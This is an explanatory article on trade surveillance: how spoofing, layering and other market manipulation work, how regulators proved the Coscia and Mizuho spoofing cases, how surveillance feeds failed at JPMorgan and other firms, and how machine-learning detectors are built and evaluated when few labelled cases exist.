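# Detecting market manipulation and trading fraud with machine learning, and the risks of automated surveillance

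## What market manipulation is and how it is watched for

Market manipulation is conduct that gives other traders a false picture of the supply, demand or price of something that trades, such as a share, bond or futures contract. Most countries with organised markets forbid it. They also forbid insider trading, which exploits secret information and doesn't require a false picture. Exchanges, brokers and regulators look for both by searching records of orders and trades, which is called trade surveillance. Software searches the records first because they are far too large for people to read. Much of that software applies rules that people write, and a growing part of it uses machine learning, which derives tests from past data.

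### The order book

Most exchanges run on an order book, the list of buy and sell orders waiting at each price. A trader who is willing to wait enters a limit order, which names the worst price the trader will accept, say $20.00 to buy 500 shares. If nobody will sell at $20.00, the order waits. A trader in a hurry enters a market order, which trades at once against the best order waiting on the other side. The best bid is the highest price a waiting buyer will pay, the best offer is the lowest price a waiting seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between them. Traders can cancel an order until it trades.

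Traders read the order book for hints about where the price will go. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) cites several studies that found strong statistical links between an imbalance of buy and sell orders in the book and the orders that arrive next. It suggests that some traders buy whenever the waiting buy orders outweigh the sell orders by more than some threshold. A manipulator can exploit traders who do this.

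Suppose the best bid for a share is $20.00 and the best offer is $20.05, with 500 shares at each price. A trader has 500 shares to sell and could sell them now at $20.00. Instead, the trader enters five buy orders of 1,000 shares each at $19.99. The order book now shows 5,500 shares wanted and 500 for sale, an imbalance that a surveillance system would measure. Other buyers, or their programs, expect the price to rise, and one of them bids $20.03 for 500 shares to get in first. The trader sells to that buyer and then cancels all 5,000 shares of buy orders. The trader has made $15 more than by selling at $20.00, and the buyer owns shares in a market where most of the demand has just disappeared.

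The trader took some risk, since anyone could have sold into the five buy orders while they stood. But a seller would have had to use up the bids at $20.03 and $20.00 first. For this reason, *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020), which models the costs of spoofing, concludes that it is more likely away from the best price.

Fifteen dollars is a small profit, so a trader has to repeat the scheme many times to make much money. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, commissioned a program that ran it in both directions, buying low and then selling high, and finished a round in about two-thirds of a second. Over about ten weeks in 2011, the program sent more than 450,000 large orders and made him $1.4 million, according to *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the decision in which the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, upheld his conviction and three-year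 sentence.

### The main abuses

The trader in the example was spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. If the trader had spread the five buy orders over five prices, from $19.99 down to $19.95, this would also have been layering, which is spoofing with several orders at different prices. The law professor Gideon Mark, in *Spoofing and Layering* (2019), warns that no definition of spoofing is universally accepted and that people often use the two words interchangeably. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) covers both in a single entry in its annexed list of manipulative practices. The entry describes multiple or large orders on one side of the book, often away from the best price, which the trader enters in order to trade on the other side and then removes.

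The European Commission revised that list this year. Its *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) keep the spoofing entry almost word for word. The more useful change for surveillance is a new point that lets firms and authorities assess any of the practices over a period longer or shorter than a trading day. The Commission considers this particularly relevant to algorithmic trading and to thinly traded instruments. The revision entered into force on 5 August, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026).

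Marking the close is trading near the end of the session to push the closing price. A few cents can matter a lot, because funds value their holdings at the closing price and some derivative payouts depend on it. In one variant on the Commission's list, a trader can distort the likely price without trading, by placing large orders a few minutes before an auction sets the price and cancelling them seconds before the order book freezes. Until the orders are cancelled, the likely price looks higher or lower than it should.

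Wash trading is trading with oneself or an accomplice to make a market look more active than it is. Shares move between accounts and the reported volume goes up, but nobody's exposure to the price changes.

In a pump-and-dump, the manipulator buys a stock, drives its price up with more buying or misleading good news, and then sells to those who followed. The scheme is old, but manipulators have new ways of finding buyers. FINRA's *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the private body that oversees US brokers, describes fraudsters who invite people into "investment clubs" on social media and tell them when to buy and at what price. Others break into strangers' brokerage accounts, sell the holdings and use the proceeds to buy the stock they are pumping.

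Insider trading is trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty or a rule. If a lawyer working on a takeover buys the target's shares the week before the announcement, the orders are genuine and look normal in the order book, so detection depends on the timing and who the buyer knows.

### Why intent is the hard part

Cancelling an order is ordinary. A market maker, a firm that offers both to buy and to sell and earns the spread between the two prices, has to replace its orders whenever the market moves, so it cancels most of them. Coscia argued on appeal that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and that nothing tangible separated his intentions from theirs. The figure is his, and the court rejected the argument he based on it. A buyer may also wait at the bid, lose patience, cancel the order and pay the offer price instead. *Latency and liquidity provision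 in a limit order book* gives this and spoofing as two possible reasons for the bursts of cancellations it observes just before market orders arrive.

So legality depends on what the trader intended. Congress made spoofing an offence in 2010 and defined it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. The CFTC (2013), the US futures regulator, said in its guidance that recklessness is not enough to violate the ban, and that cancelling in good faith as part of a real attempt to trade is lawful. It also said that a partial fill does not clear the trader, and that a single instance can be a violation if the intent was there.

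The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU, starts with the effects of an order. It prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, with an exception for legitimate reasons and accepted market practice. Intention still matters, because an order to buy 500 contracts is a misleading signal mainly if the person who placed it does not want 500 contracts. Linklaters' *Upper Tribunal turns trader in its latest landmark spoofing case*, a law firm's note on the leading UK decision, discusses the test under the heading "It's all about intention".

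An order record shows the account, price, size and time but not the trader's intent, so prosecutors look elsewhere for evidence of it. In Coscia's trial, the programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". According to Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*, colleagues of three former JPMorgan metals traders testified that the defendants had taught them to spoof and grew angry when somebody traded against the spoof orders before they could cancel them.

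Without direct evidence of intent, investigators infer it from trading patterns. Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Market Manipulation Cases Set Stage for More Enforcement* lists common ones, including how much of the trader's order volume is canceled, whether small orders fill while large ones do not, and how briefly the large orders stay in the book compared with other traders' large orders. In one extreme case, Coscia placed 24,814 large orders on one exchange group and traded on 0.5% of them, while about 52% of his 6,782 small orders filled.

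### Who has to look

A trading venue sees every order in its own book but often knows only which member firm sent it. A broker knows its customers but sees only the orders it handles. A regulator can demand records from both, usually long afterwards.

In the EU, Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation sets out who must detect and report suspected market abuse. FIN-FSA's *Reporting obligation concerning the prevention and detection of market abuse*, a guide from the Finnish regulator, lists market operators, investment firms that run a venue, and anyone whose profession is passing on or executing orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016) requires them to be able to analyse every order placed, changed or cancelled, using systems that produce alerts. An alert means that some activity needs review, not that wrongdoing has been found. Trained staff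 must then analyse the activity. The UK's version of Article 16 imposes the same duty, with reports going to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's markets regulator.

In the US, FINRA's Rule 3110 requires brokers to review trades in their own and their employees' accounts for insider trading and manipulation, and to investigate suspicious ones promptly. FINRA also faults brokers that fail to monitor their customers for manipulative patterns. Exchanges police their own markets. The CFTC oversees futures trading, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees share trading.

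### One case, from a query to a ban

In the summer of 2016, three traders at Mizuho International in London were trading futures on Italian government bonds on Eurex, a German derivatives exchange. Their desk was a minor market maker that quoted bond prices to clients and used the futures to hedge, according to Clifford Chance's *Upper Tribunal decision in Urra Lopez Sheth v FCA* (2025). The Upper Tribunal, the UK court that later heard the case, gives a detailed account in its judgment, *Lopez Gonzalez Sheth Urra v The FCA* (2025).

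Mizuho's monitoring tool did not cover futures orders, so nobody at the firm could have received an alert. An American affiliate passed the orders to the exchange, Eurex, and did monitor them, but it raised no concerns. On 26 July 2016 Eurex sent a letter about two episodes on 29 June. In the first, four buy orders, each for 200 or 500 contracts, entered the book. Seconds later, sell orders for 25 contracts traded, and the four buy orders disappeared from the book without trading.

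Mizuho's compliance staff then reviewed the alert in the usual way, interviewing the traders, examining the futures orders for a sample of days, reading messages and listening to telephone calls. The evidence was mixed. On the sampled days, a third of the large orders had no small order on the other side, which suggested that the large orders might have had another purpose. But where there was a small order, the large one was usually cancelled within seconds of the small one being filled. Before the review was complete, Mizuho told Eurex that the orders were real and executable, and the exchange asked no further questions.

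When a review ends in reasonable suspicion, EU rules require the firm to send the regulator a confidential suspicious transaction and order report without delay. The Commission does not want a report for every alert, and it does not let firms hold reports back to send in a batch. The firm must keep the suspect from finding out, so it may not ask them for details missing from the form.

The FCA's investigators built their case on 233 episodes over two months. By their count, the three traders cancelled 98.5% of their large orders before any part traded, against 27.72% for everyone else's large orders in the same contract. The traders placed 1.93% of their large orders at the best price, compared with 80.34% for everyone else. The order sizes were also odd, since 13 of 36 large orders that Diego Urra, the head of the desk, placed in episodes where he acted alone were for exactly 444 contracts.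 A market maker hedging a real position would need a different number nearly every time.

The traders did not dispute which orders they had entered and cancelled, but they disputed the reason. Urra and Poojan Sheth said they had been trying to find hidden demand, and Jorge Lopez Gonzalez said he had been hedging client orders he expected. In October 2022 the FCA decided to ban and fine all three. In July 2025, nine years after the trading, the tribunal rejected their explanations, found that each had acted deliberately and dishonestly, and upheld the bans. It set the fines at £223,400 for Urra, £100,000 for Lopez Gonzalez and £57,600 for Sheth. The FCA had sought larger fines from Urra and Sheth.

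*Tribunal upholds spoofing decision despite no 'smoking gun'*, a report in the trade press, took the ruling to mean that trading patterns alone can prove manipulation to a UK regulator's standard. That seems right as far as it goes, but the tribunal had more than patterns in front of it. It heard the traders give evidence, and it had a compliance note from August 2016 in which Sheth remarked that large orders on the opposite side often helped the desk get its small ones done. (The traders challenged the accuracy of the notes.)

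### Rules, and models that learn

The simplest automatic detector is a rule with thresholds. For example, a rule might raise an alert when a trader's waiting orders on one side of the book are at least ten times the size of their order on the other side, the smaller order trades, and 90% of the larger side is gone ten seconds later. The spoofing example above, with 5,000 shares against 500, triggers this rule.

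The first episode in the Eurex letter does not trigger the alert if the rule checks each trader separately. Sheth had entered orders to buy 1,500 of the contracts and was selling none. Lopez Gonzalez was selling 25 but had entered orders to buy only 200, a ratio of 8. If the rule combines the two traders' orders, the ratio is 68 and the alert goes off. But a rule that combines the orders of everyone at a firm also combines those of unrelated customers, one of whom may cancel an order to buy 5,000 shares just as another sells 500.

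*Protecting Retail Investors from Order Book Spoofing using a GRU-based Detection Model* (2021) applied a rule of this type to trading in the cryptocurrency ether. The rule required, among other things, that the cancelled order had stood close to the best price and that prices became more volatile afterwards. In one episode it flagged four very large buy orders. The manipulation clearly extended beyond those four orders, so the researchers marked its start and end by hand.

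A mark like that, which records whether an example is manipulation, is called a label. Supervised learning means training a model on many labelled examples until it can label new ones. Kularatnam and Stathaki (2024), in *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks*, trained a model on snapshots of the order book for five stocks, each labelled as no spoofing, spoofing on the buy side or spoofing on the sell side. A program had assigned the labels, so the model learned to imitate that program.

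Anomaly detection needs few or no labeled examples. The model learns what trading usually looks like and flags whatever departs from it. But unusual trading is often innocent, such as when a pension fund sells a large holding in one afternoon. Manipulation that is repeated every day may also start to look normal.

Recall and precision measure how well these detectors work. Recall is the share of real manipulation that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its alerts that are real manipulation. If 100 spoofing episodes happen in a month and a detector raises 400 alerts, 80 of which each flag a different real episode, its recall is 80% and its precision is 20%. Four in five alerts therefore send analysts to look at innocent trading. Analysts can estimate precision by working through the alerts, but recall is harder to estimate because nobody has a list of the episodes that went unnoticed.

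People tend to quote accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, but it can mislead badly. With all three labels, Kularatnam and Stathaki's model reached 86% accuracy but only 46% on the F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. Where nearly all trading is innocent, a detector that never raised an alert would be close to 100% accurate.

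## Collecting order and trade records and turning them into measurements

In the spoofing example, the five large buy orders never traded. A surveillance system that received only completed trades would have one record of the episode, a sale of 500 shares at $20.03, and no model could detect the spoofing from that record. The records a firm or regulator collects therefore limit what any detector can catch.

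### What each level of data shows

People in the industry sort market data into levels. *Detecting Financial Market Manipulation with Statistical Physics Tools* (Li, Polukarov and Ventre, 2023) uses Level 1 for prices and traded volume over a period, Level 2 for data that adds the total size of the orders waiting at each price, and Level 3 for a record of every order that enters the book, leaves it or trades. Usage varies, and many people count the best bid and offer as Level 1. None of the levels includes the traders' names.

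Prices and volumes are enough to spot some abuses. In a pump-and-dump, price and volume rise and then fall, and marking the close may produce a burst of buying in the last minutes of trading. Wash trading also raises volume, but unless the records identify the traders, a trade between two accounts owned by the same person looks the same as a trade between strangers.

Level 2 data shows large orders arriving and leaving. In the example, the total at $19.99 goes from nothing to 5,000 shares and back to nothing. But the total doesn't show whether one buyer cancelled 5,000 shares or five buyers cancelled 1,000 each. If one trader cancels 1,000 shares just as another enters 1,000, the total doesn't change. Totals also fall when orders trade, so a detector has to check each fall against the trade record. *Protecting Retail Investors from Order Book Spoofing using a GRU-based Detection Model*, which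 worked from changes in such totals, attributed its ether episode to one wealthy trader with a bot because the pattern was so regular, which is a reasonable guess that the totals can't confirm.

With Level 3 data a detector can follow each order from entry to cancellation, but it can't tell which orders came from the same trader. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, had data on every bitcoin and ether order on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. They still couldn't link a spoofer's misleading buy orders to the genuine sell order, which may have been placed well before them, and could only look for hints. When several suspicious orders arrived almost together, they often had similar, round-number sizes, which suggests one sender. But market makers also place orders at several prices at once, so what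 looks like layering may be ordinary business.

When each order includes the trader's identity, the detector can compare the 5,000 shares of buy orders with the same trader's 500-share sale. It can also find accounts that trade with themselves and compare a trader's activity with their own past. But the identity has to be precise enough. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* points out that the central clearing house, which stands between the two sides of a trade, mainly sees a broker's code, and one code can cover thousands of customers. A person can also hold accounts at two brokers, or split the work with a colleague, as the Mizuho traders did in one of the episodes Eurex queried. Even a perfect identity isn't enough to detect insider trading, because order records don't include news announcements, jobs or friendships. Data this detailed is also sensitive, which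 is one reason few people outside the venues, brokers and regulators get it.

### Manipulation across venues and related instruments

Many shares trade on several venues at once. If the trader in the example places the buy orders on one exchange and sells on another, the first exchange has a record only of buy orders for 5,000 shares that entered and left without trading, and the second has a record only of an ordinary sale of 500 shares.

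Joining the two records helps but also produces new false alarms. A trader who wants 500 shares may bid for 500 on each of three exchanges, buy on whichever exchange fills the order first and cancel the other two bids. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* cites research showing that fast traders trade on one venue while cancelling on others. This behaviour is not in itself evidence of spoofing.

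Related instruments cause a similar problem. Suppose a trader holds options on 50,000 shares that pay the amount by which the closing price exceeds $20 per share. Just before the close, with the share at $20.00, the trader buys 3,000 shares at an average of $20.10, which pushes the closing price to $20.20. The trader sells them the next morning at $20.00, losing $300 on the shares but receiving $10,000 from the options. In the share exchange's records, the trade is one small losing purchase among many near the close, and the options position that explains it is in the options records.

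In Fabre and Challet's model, a large bitcoin order changed the predicted price of ether, and the change was greater when the order was larger or closer to the best price. Ether orders had a weaker and less regular effect on bitcoin. These are a model's predictions, averaged over only ten moments for each combination of size and distance, so they suggest that spoofing ether with bitcoin orders is possible but don't show that anybody does it. Fabre and Challet calculated what such a spoofer would expect to earn but did not search for real cases, because they considered the search too hard without trader identities.

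To join records, a regulator needs a common identity for each trader and synchronized clocks. If two exchanges' clocks differ by five milliseconds, a cancellation can appear to come before the trade that prompted it. FINRA has moved its surveillance to a newer US audit trail that follows orders across venues, but a single broker or bank cannot follow them this way. Haque (2026) suggests in *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance* that AI could help track abuse across instruments and venues.

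### From messages to measurements

An exchange's feed is a long list of messages, each of which reports that an order entered, changed, left or traded. Software replays the messages in sequence to rebuild the order book at every moment, and then calculates measurements from it. A common one is the order-book imbalance:

imbalance = (bid size − ask size) / (bid size + ask size)

It runs from −1, when all the waiting orders are to sell, to +1, when all are to buy. With 500 shares on each side, it is 0. Adding the 5,000 shares of buy orders raises it to (5,500 − 500) / (5,500 + 500), or 0.83.

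That calculation counts orders at every price. Much of the research counts only the orders at the best bid and the best offer, and here the choice decides whether the detector notices anything:

| Moment | Shares wanted | Shares for sale | Imbalance, all prices | Imbalance, best prices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spoof orders | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Five buy orders enter at $19.99 | 5,500 | 500 | 0.83 | 0 |
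| Another buyer bids $20.03 for 500 | 6,000 | 500 | 0.85 | 0 |
| The trader sells to that buyer | 5,500 | 500 | 0.83 | 0 |
| The trader cancels the buy orders | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The last column never changes, because the spoof orders are always priced below the best bid. Fabre and Challet raise this objection to earlier models of spoofing.

A compromise is to count the orders at every price but give each price a weight. If orders at the best price count in full and orders one step behind count half, the five buy orders raise the imbalance to (3,000 − 500) / (3,000 + 500), or 0.71. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* estimated such weights from Canadian exchange data. As Fabre and Challet note, the weights did not simply shrink with distance from the best price, so an order deeper in the book may sometimes move the price more than one close to the front.

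Surveillance should also measure the order book at least as deeply as the exchange displays it, because other traders can see that far. Until the end of 2001, the Korean exchange displayed the total size of all buy orders and all sell orders, along with the sizes at the five best prices on each side. The totals included orders far from the market, so a trader could inflate them with little risk of trading. In 2002 the exchange stopped displaying the totals to discourage spoofing, and showed ten prices on each side instead of five.

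Imbalance describes the whole book, and a book can be lopsided for innocent reasons. Other measurements describe particular orders and traders.

The cancellation ratio is the amount a trader cancels divided by the amount entered. In the example it is 5,000 of 5,500 shares, or 91%. That figure means little on its own, because in the Coinbase data that Li and colleagues used, traders eventually cancelled about 98.6% of the orders that entered the book. The ratio is more useful when the detector calculates it separately for each side or each size of order. In the example, the trader cancelled all of the buy orders and none of the sell order.

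Order lifetime is the time from entry to cancellation. Measuring it requires Level 3 data and a careful definition, because some systems record a cancellation and a new order when a trader changes an order's price by a cent. One order that stood for a minute can then look like twenty that stood for three seconds each. The detector has to link these records before it measures the order's lifetime.

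An order's distance from the best price is the gap between its price and the best price on its side. The spoof orders enter one cent away, or 5 basis points (hundredths of a percent). After the other buyer bids $20.03, the distance grows to four cents although the spoof orders haven't moved, so a detector should store the distance at entry as well as the latest one.

Fabre and Challet ran their model on 88 million bitcoin orders from four days in December 2024, of which 8.6 million were worth at least $4,500. It labelled 31% of these large orders suspicious. The suspicious orders were on average 7.45 basis points from the best price, about one and a half cents on a $20 share, compared with 4.06 for the other large orders. No suspicious order was at the best price. Fabre and Challet take this as evidence that spoofers avoid the best price, but the result is partly circular. The model labels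 an order suspicious when it calculates that a spoofer would profit from placing it, and that calculation already accounts for the risk of an unwanted trade, which is greatest at the best price.

The last measurement is how much the same trader traded on the opposite side while the large order stood, or in the few seconds before cancelling it. In the example, this is 500 shares, a tenth of the size of the buy orders. The sequence matters because a trader who cancels first and sells a minute later no longer has the orders on display to help the sale. If the records don't identify traders, the detector has to count everyone's trades on the opposite side. A busy market nearly always has some, so the measurement is much weaker.

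These measurements turn an episode into a row of numbers for a machine learning model. The spoofing example might become an imbalance of 0.83, a cancellation ratio of 91%, a lifetime of four seconds, a distance of 5 basis points and an opposite-side trade of 500 shares. The model receives only these numbers, not the orders, so it can't detect a manipulator's trick that none of the measurements captures.

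### The time scale

Most measurements cover a period of time, and a long period can hide an event completely. If the imbalance stands at 0.83 for ten minutes and at 0 for the rest of an hour, the hourly average is 0.14, which looks ordinary. If the trader also runs the scheme in the other direction during that hour, and the imbalance stands at −0.83 for ten minutes, the average is 0.

Snapshots can also miss short events. Li and colleagues criticise earlier studies that recorded the order book once a minute. Coscia's program finished a round in about two-thirds of a second, so a snapshot every minute has about a one in ninety chance of landing inside any given round. Li and colleagues use every order record and say that they lose no information about timing, but they add up the records in steps of a tenth of a second, which loses the sequence of events within each step. That would probably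 be fine for Coscia's rounds, which lasted six or seven steps each, but it would be too coarse for deciding which of two trading programs reacted to the other.

Very short windows miss slow schemes, because someone who pumps a stock for three weeks may never do anything odd within a single second. The usual solution is to calculate the same measurement over windows of several lengths and give the detector all the results.

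Fabre and Challet do this with fading weights in place of fixed windows. Each new order adds an amount to a running total for its side of the book:

contribution = size × e^(−βt) × e^(−ηδ)

Here *t* is the time in seconds since the order arrived, δ is its distance in basis points, and β and η set how quickly its contribution fades with time and distance. The researchers combine three values of β with four of η, so each order contributes to twelve totals. On arrival, a 5,000-share order 5 basis points away counts as about 3,030 shares when η is 0.1 and about 34 when η is 1. The model can then learn which totals predict the price.

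At the slowest of Fabre and Challet's three time settings, with β at 10, an order's contribution falls to 37% of its initial value after a tenth of a second and to almost nothing after a full second, even if the order is still in the book. This fast decay suits their model, which predicts the price one second ahead, but a firm that wanted to catch orders standing for half a minute would need slower settings.

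### When records go missing

All of these calculations assume that the messages arrived. When messages are missing, the system raises fewer alerts, just as it would if traders were behaving well.

The largest known case of missing surveillance data is JPMorgan's. In June 2021, while connecting a new trading exchange, the bank discovered that its surveillance was missing order and trade data from other exchanges. A wider review found gaps on at least 30 venues worldwide, some dating back to at least 2014. The CFTC's *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024) gives the fullest account. On one US futures exchange, which the order doesn't name, the bank failed to monitor billions of order messages from 2014 through 2021, more than 99% of the total. According to the bank, most of them came from three algorithmic trading firms that used its sponsored access, which lets clients send orders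 straight to an exchange under the broker's membership.

The cause was that the bank had not set up certain data feeds to send complete records to its surveillance tools. A quarterly check compared some of the bank's records for completeness, but it left out feeds that came directly from exchanges because staff had assumed that an exchange's own data was a "golden source" that needed no testing. The bank's copy was incomplete, even though the exchange's data may well have been perfect.

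The gap also persisted through an investigation into spoofing. In September 2020 JPMorgan settled charges over years of spoofing in metals and Treasury futures, and it told the CFTC that its systems now monitored trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges. The bank says it did not know about the gaps at the time. In *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action*, Johnson (2024), a CFTC commissioner, writes that the improvements the bank had promoted in 2020 failed, and that relying on an outside supplier is no defence when the surveillance doesn't work.

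Three regulators fined JPMorgan a total of about $448 million in 2024. In March, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2024), which supervises US national banks, imposed $250 million, and the Federal Reserve (2024) imposed about $98.2 million on the same day. In May, the CFTC imposed $200 million but agreed to count $100 million of the other two fines towards it. JPMorgan admitted the CFTC's account of the scope and causes of the gaps.

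It is less clear whether the missing records hid any manipulation. According to Banking Dive, the bank said in February 2024 that its own review of the missed data was nearly complete and had found no employee misconduct and no harm to clients or the market. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026) reported that the OCC ended its order this March without explaining why. Banking Dive found no sign at the time that the Federal Reserve had ended its own.

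Smaller versions of the failure are common enough that the UK regulator, the FCA, devoted much of its newsletter *Market Watch 79* (2024) to them. The newsletter describes three unnamed firms.

Firm A bought a surveillance system whose insider trading alert required both a large price move and a news story. The news feed was switched off and nobody noticed, so the alert could not go off for more than three years. Firm A found out when the FCA asked about a suspicious trade that the firm had never reported.

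Firm B wrote its own alert for insider trading in corporate bonds. The alert was supposed to go off when a bond's price moved sharply within a set period after a trade. Because of a coding mistake, it went off only if the firm also traded that bond on the day of the move. If somebody bought a rarely traded bond on Monday and its price jumped on Wednesday, the purchase would not be flagged unless the firm also traded the bond on Wednesday. The fault lasted for years because the alert otherwise worked well, and some of its alerts led to reports to the regulator. It was discovered when somebody on the trading side raised a concern and the compliance team found that the system had produced no alert for it.

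Firm C had the same weak point as JPMorgan. Some of its clients connected directly to a trading venue, and the separate feed that was supposed to bring their orders into the surveillance system failed to do so for several years. The system kept producing alerts on the firm's other business, which may have reassured people that it was working.

Last month Jakubowski (2026) reported in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* that the FCA had again found failures at wholesale banks that led to undetected gaps in monitoring.

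### Checks that catch the gaps

The firm checks for missing records by comparing its surveillance system's daily counts of orders, changes, cancellations and trades with each venue's own figures. Comparing trades alone isn't enough, because spoof orders rarely trade and a system could hold every trade while missing all the cancellations.

The comparison also has to be fine-grained. Suppose a venue counts a million messages from a firm in a day, and the firm accepts differences of up to 1%. If one client's 8,000 messages are missing from the firm's records, the difference is 0.8% and the check passes, although the firm isn't monitoring that client at all. Counting messages separately for each client connection would expose the gap. OCC's *Consent Order* required JPMorgan to compare its order and trade data with the venues' automatically, and to use another effective control wherever that wasn't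 possible.

Counting works only for venues that the firm has included, so the same order required a complete and accurate list of the venues where the bank trades. It also barred the bank from joining new ones without the regulator's agreement. A firm can check its list against records that surveillance staff don't control, such as the exchanges' invoices.

Missing messages can also be detected from the records themselves. Shares that enter the book must trade, be removed without trading or still be waiting. If 10,000 shares entered an empty book, 1,000 traded and 6,000 were removed without trading, then 3,000 should remain. If the rebuilt book shows any other number, a message has been lost. Exchanges often number their messages, so a jump from 5,016 to 5,018 means one is missing. A single lost cancellation can cause a lasting error. If the software misses the cancellation of one of the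 five spoof orders, 1,000 shares that no longer exist stay in the rebuilt book, and its imbalance settles at 0.5 instead of 0.

None of this would have helped Firm A, whose order records were probably complete. Its system treated a missing news feed as if there were no news. A better system would record "no data" and "no news" as different values and raise a technical warning for the first. Firms can also monitor alert counts. If an alert normally goes off twice a month at irregular times, three months of silence should happen by chance only about once in 400 such periods, so the firm should find out why.

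Firm B's fault was in its system's logic, and a tester can find such faults by running the system on made-up trades that should set off an alert. In one version, the tester enters a bond purchase on Monday and a price jump on Wednesday, with no other trades. A second version adds a trade on Wednesday. If only the second version sets off the alert, the alert wrongly depends on the Wednesday trade. About half of the nine banks the FCA reviewed focused their testing mainly on adjusting thresholds, which would not have found this mistake.

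Li and colleagues had no confirmed cases of spoofing in their data, so they tested their method by inserting invented spoofing orders into an hour of real records from May 2022, during the collapse of the cryptocurrency LUNA.

A test case inserted directly into the surveillance database tests the alert but skips the feed, which is where JPMorgan and Firm C failed. A better test starts with messages in the venue's own format and follows them to an analyst's screen. It has to use a test connection or a copy of the feed, because entering large orders on a live exchange with the intention of cancelling them would itself be spoofing. The firm should repeat the test whenever it adds a feed or changes any system that the data passes through. The FCA asks firms whether they retest after system changes, and the OCC required JPMorgan to assess how a change to one system affects the others.

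When a check finds a gap, repairing the feed fixes only the data collected from then on. The OCC also ordered JPMorgan to search the affected period for misconduct that the missing data had hidden, which a firm can do only if it or the venue still has the old messages.

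## Obtaining labelled examples when few cases are proven

Even complete records don't show which episodes were manipulation, so someone has to label them. The most trustworthy labels come from cases that a regulator has proven, which are rare. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, searched US and Canadian enforcement records from 1997 to the start of 2009 for manipulation of closing prices. After dropping cases with missing data or no clear stock and date, they had 184 examples, each one stock on one day, from eight legal cases. Their comparison sample, from the same exchanges and months, had about 1.25 million stock-days with no prosecuted manipulation.

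A model trained on such a set learns the habits of the people in eight cases, who may not be typical. Regulators leave much of the manipulation they detect unprosecuted, largely because proving intent often requires a recorded phone call or an email. Sometimes they only warn the trader. The labels therefore over-represent manipulators who left a record of discussing their plans.

Regulators' budgets also bias the labels. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimate that a 1% increase in a regulator's budget per listed stock raises the rate of prosecution by 1.5% and cuts manipulation by 2%, so a year with many labels may be one in which the regulator was well funded. Putniņš's earlier thesis, *Closing price manipulation and the integrity of stock exchanges*, found that closing-price manipulation was more common on large exchanges but that regulators caught a higher share of it on small ones, so prosecuted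 cases over-represent small exchanges.

### Estimating the manipulation nobody proved

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimate that manipulators distort about 1% of closing prices, and that for each instance regulators prosecute, another 308 to 326 go undetected or unprosecuted. They can't separate the undetected instances from the unprosecuted ones. To count cases that nobody observed, they used detection-controlled estimation, which the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed in 1990. It jointly models committing an offence and being caught for it.

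In one hypothetical example, 20 of 100 people are manipulators. Fifty people have a high IQ and fifty a low one, with ten manipulators in each group. Regulators catch nine of the low-IQ manipulators but only one of the high-IQ ones. A researcher who counts only prosecutions would wrongly conclude that 10% of people are manipulators and that people with a low IQ are nine times as likely to be one, when the true rate is 20% in both groups.

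Suppose the researcher can also see that ten people in each group mind risk less than the others. Nine of the ten in the low-IQ group are convicted manipulators, so the researcher estimates that 90% of people with this trait manipulate. By that estimate, nine of the ten high-IQ people with the trait are manipulators, eight more than the regulators caught. The new total is 18, much closer to 20.

The full method does this in both directions at once. Let *M* be the chance that somebody manipulated a given closing price, and *D* the chance that a regulator catches and prosecutes the manipulation if it happened. Both depend on characteristics of the stock and the day. A closing price lands in the prosecuted set with probability *M* × *D* and in the other set with probability 1 − *M* × *D*. Software then looks for the effects of each characteristic that make the actual split most likely. Once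 it has them, the chance that an unprosecuted closing price was manipulated is:

M(1 − D) / (1 − M × D)

We can observe only the product of *M* and *D*. In the population that Comerton-Forde and Putniņš studied, about 0.004% of closing prices led to a prosecution. Manipulators could have distorted 1% of prices and regulators prosecuted 0.4% of the manipulation, or manipulators could have distorted 0.01% and regulators prosecuted 40%. To tell these apart, we have to assume that at least one characteristic affects only the decision to manipulate, or only the chance of being caught. In the example, attitude to risk affects only the first and IQ only the second.

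For real closing prices, the researchers used the size of the price jump at the close, the imbalance between buying and selling, and the reversal the next morning. These can set off an alert, but they happen after the manipulator has decided to act. A manipulator who expects an alert may trade more gently, however, so the size of the jump may be partly a choice. When the researchers put the jump into both halves of the model, they got similar results. The method also requires unprosecuted manipulators to share some characteristics with prosecuted ones. If a whole kind of manipulation never reaches court and has nothing in common with the kinds that do, the method can't count it.

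The second digit in the two versions of the estimate, 1.08% and 1.14%, means little. Both rest on eight cases of manipulation between 1998 and 2005, and two of the four exchanges have since introduced auctions to set some closing prices. But even if the true ratio were 30 to 1, proven cases would be a small and unrepresentative sample.

The prosecuted days had larger price jumps at the close and larger reversals than other days. But on the 1% of stock-days that Comerton-Forde and Putniņš's model rated most likely to be manipulated, trading at the close looked much like trading on any other day. The average chance of an alert catching manipulation was 0.06% on those days, against 4.5% on the remaining days. These are the model's estimates, since nobody proved manipulation on most of those days, but they suggest that a detector trained on court cases will learn to catch clumsy manipulators.

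### Where labels come from

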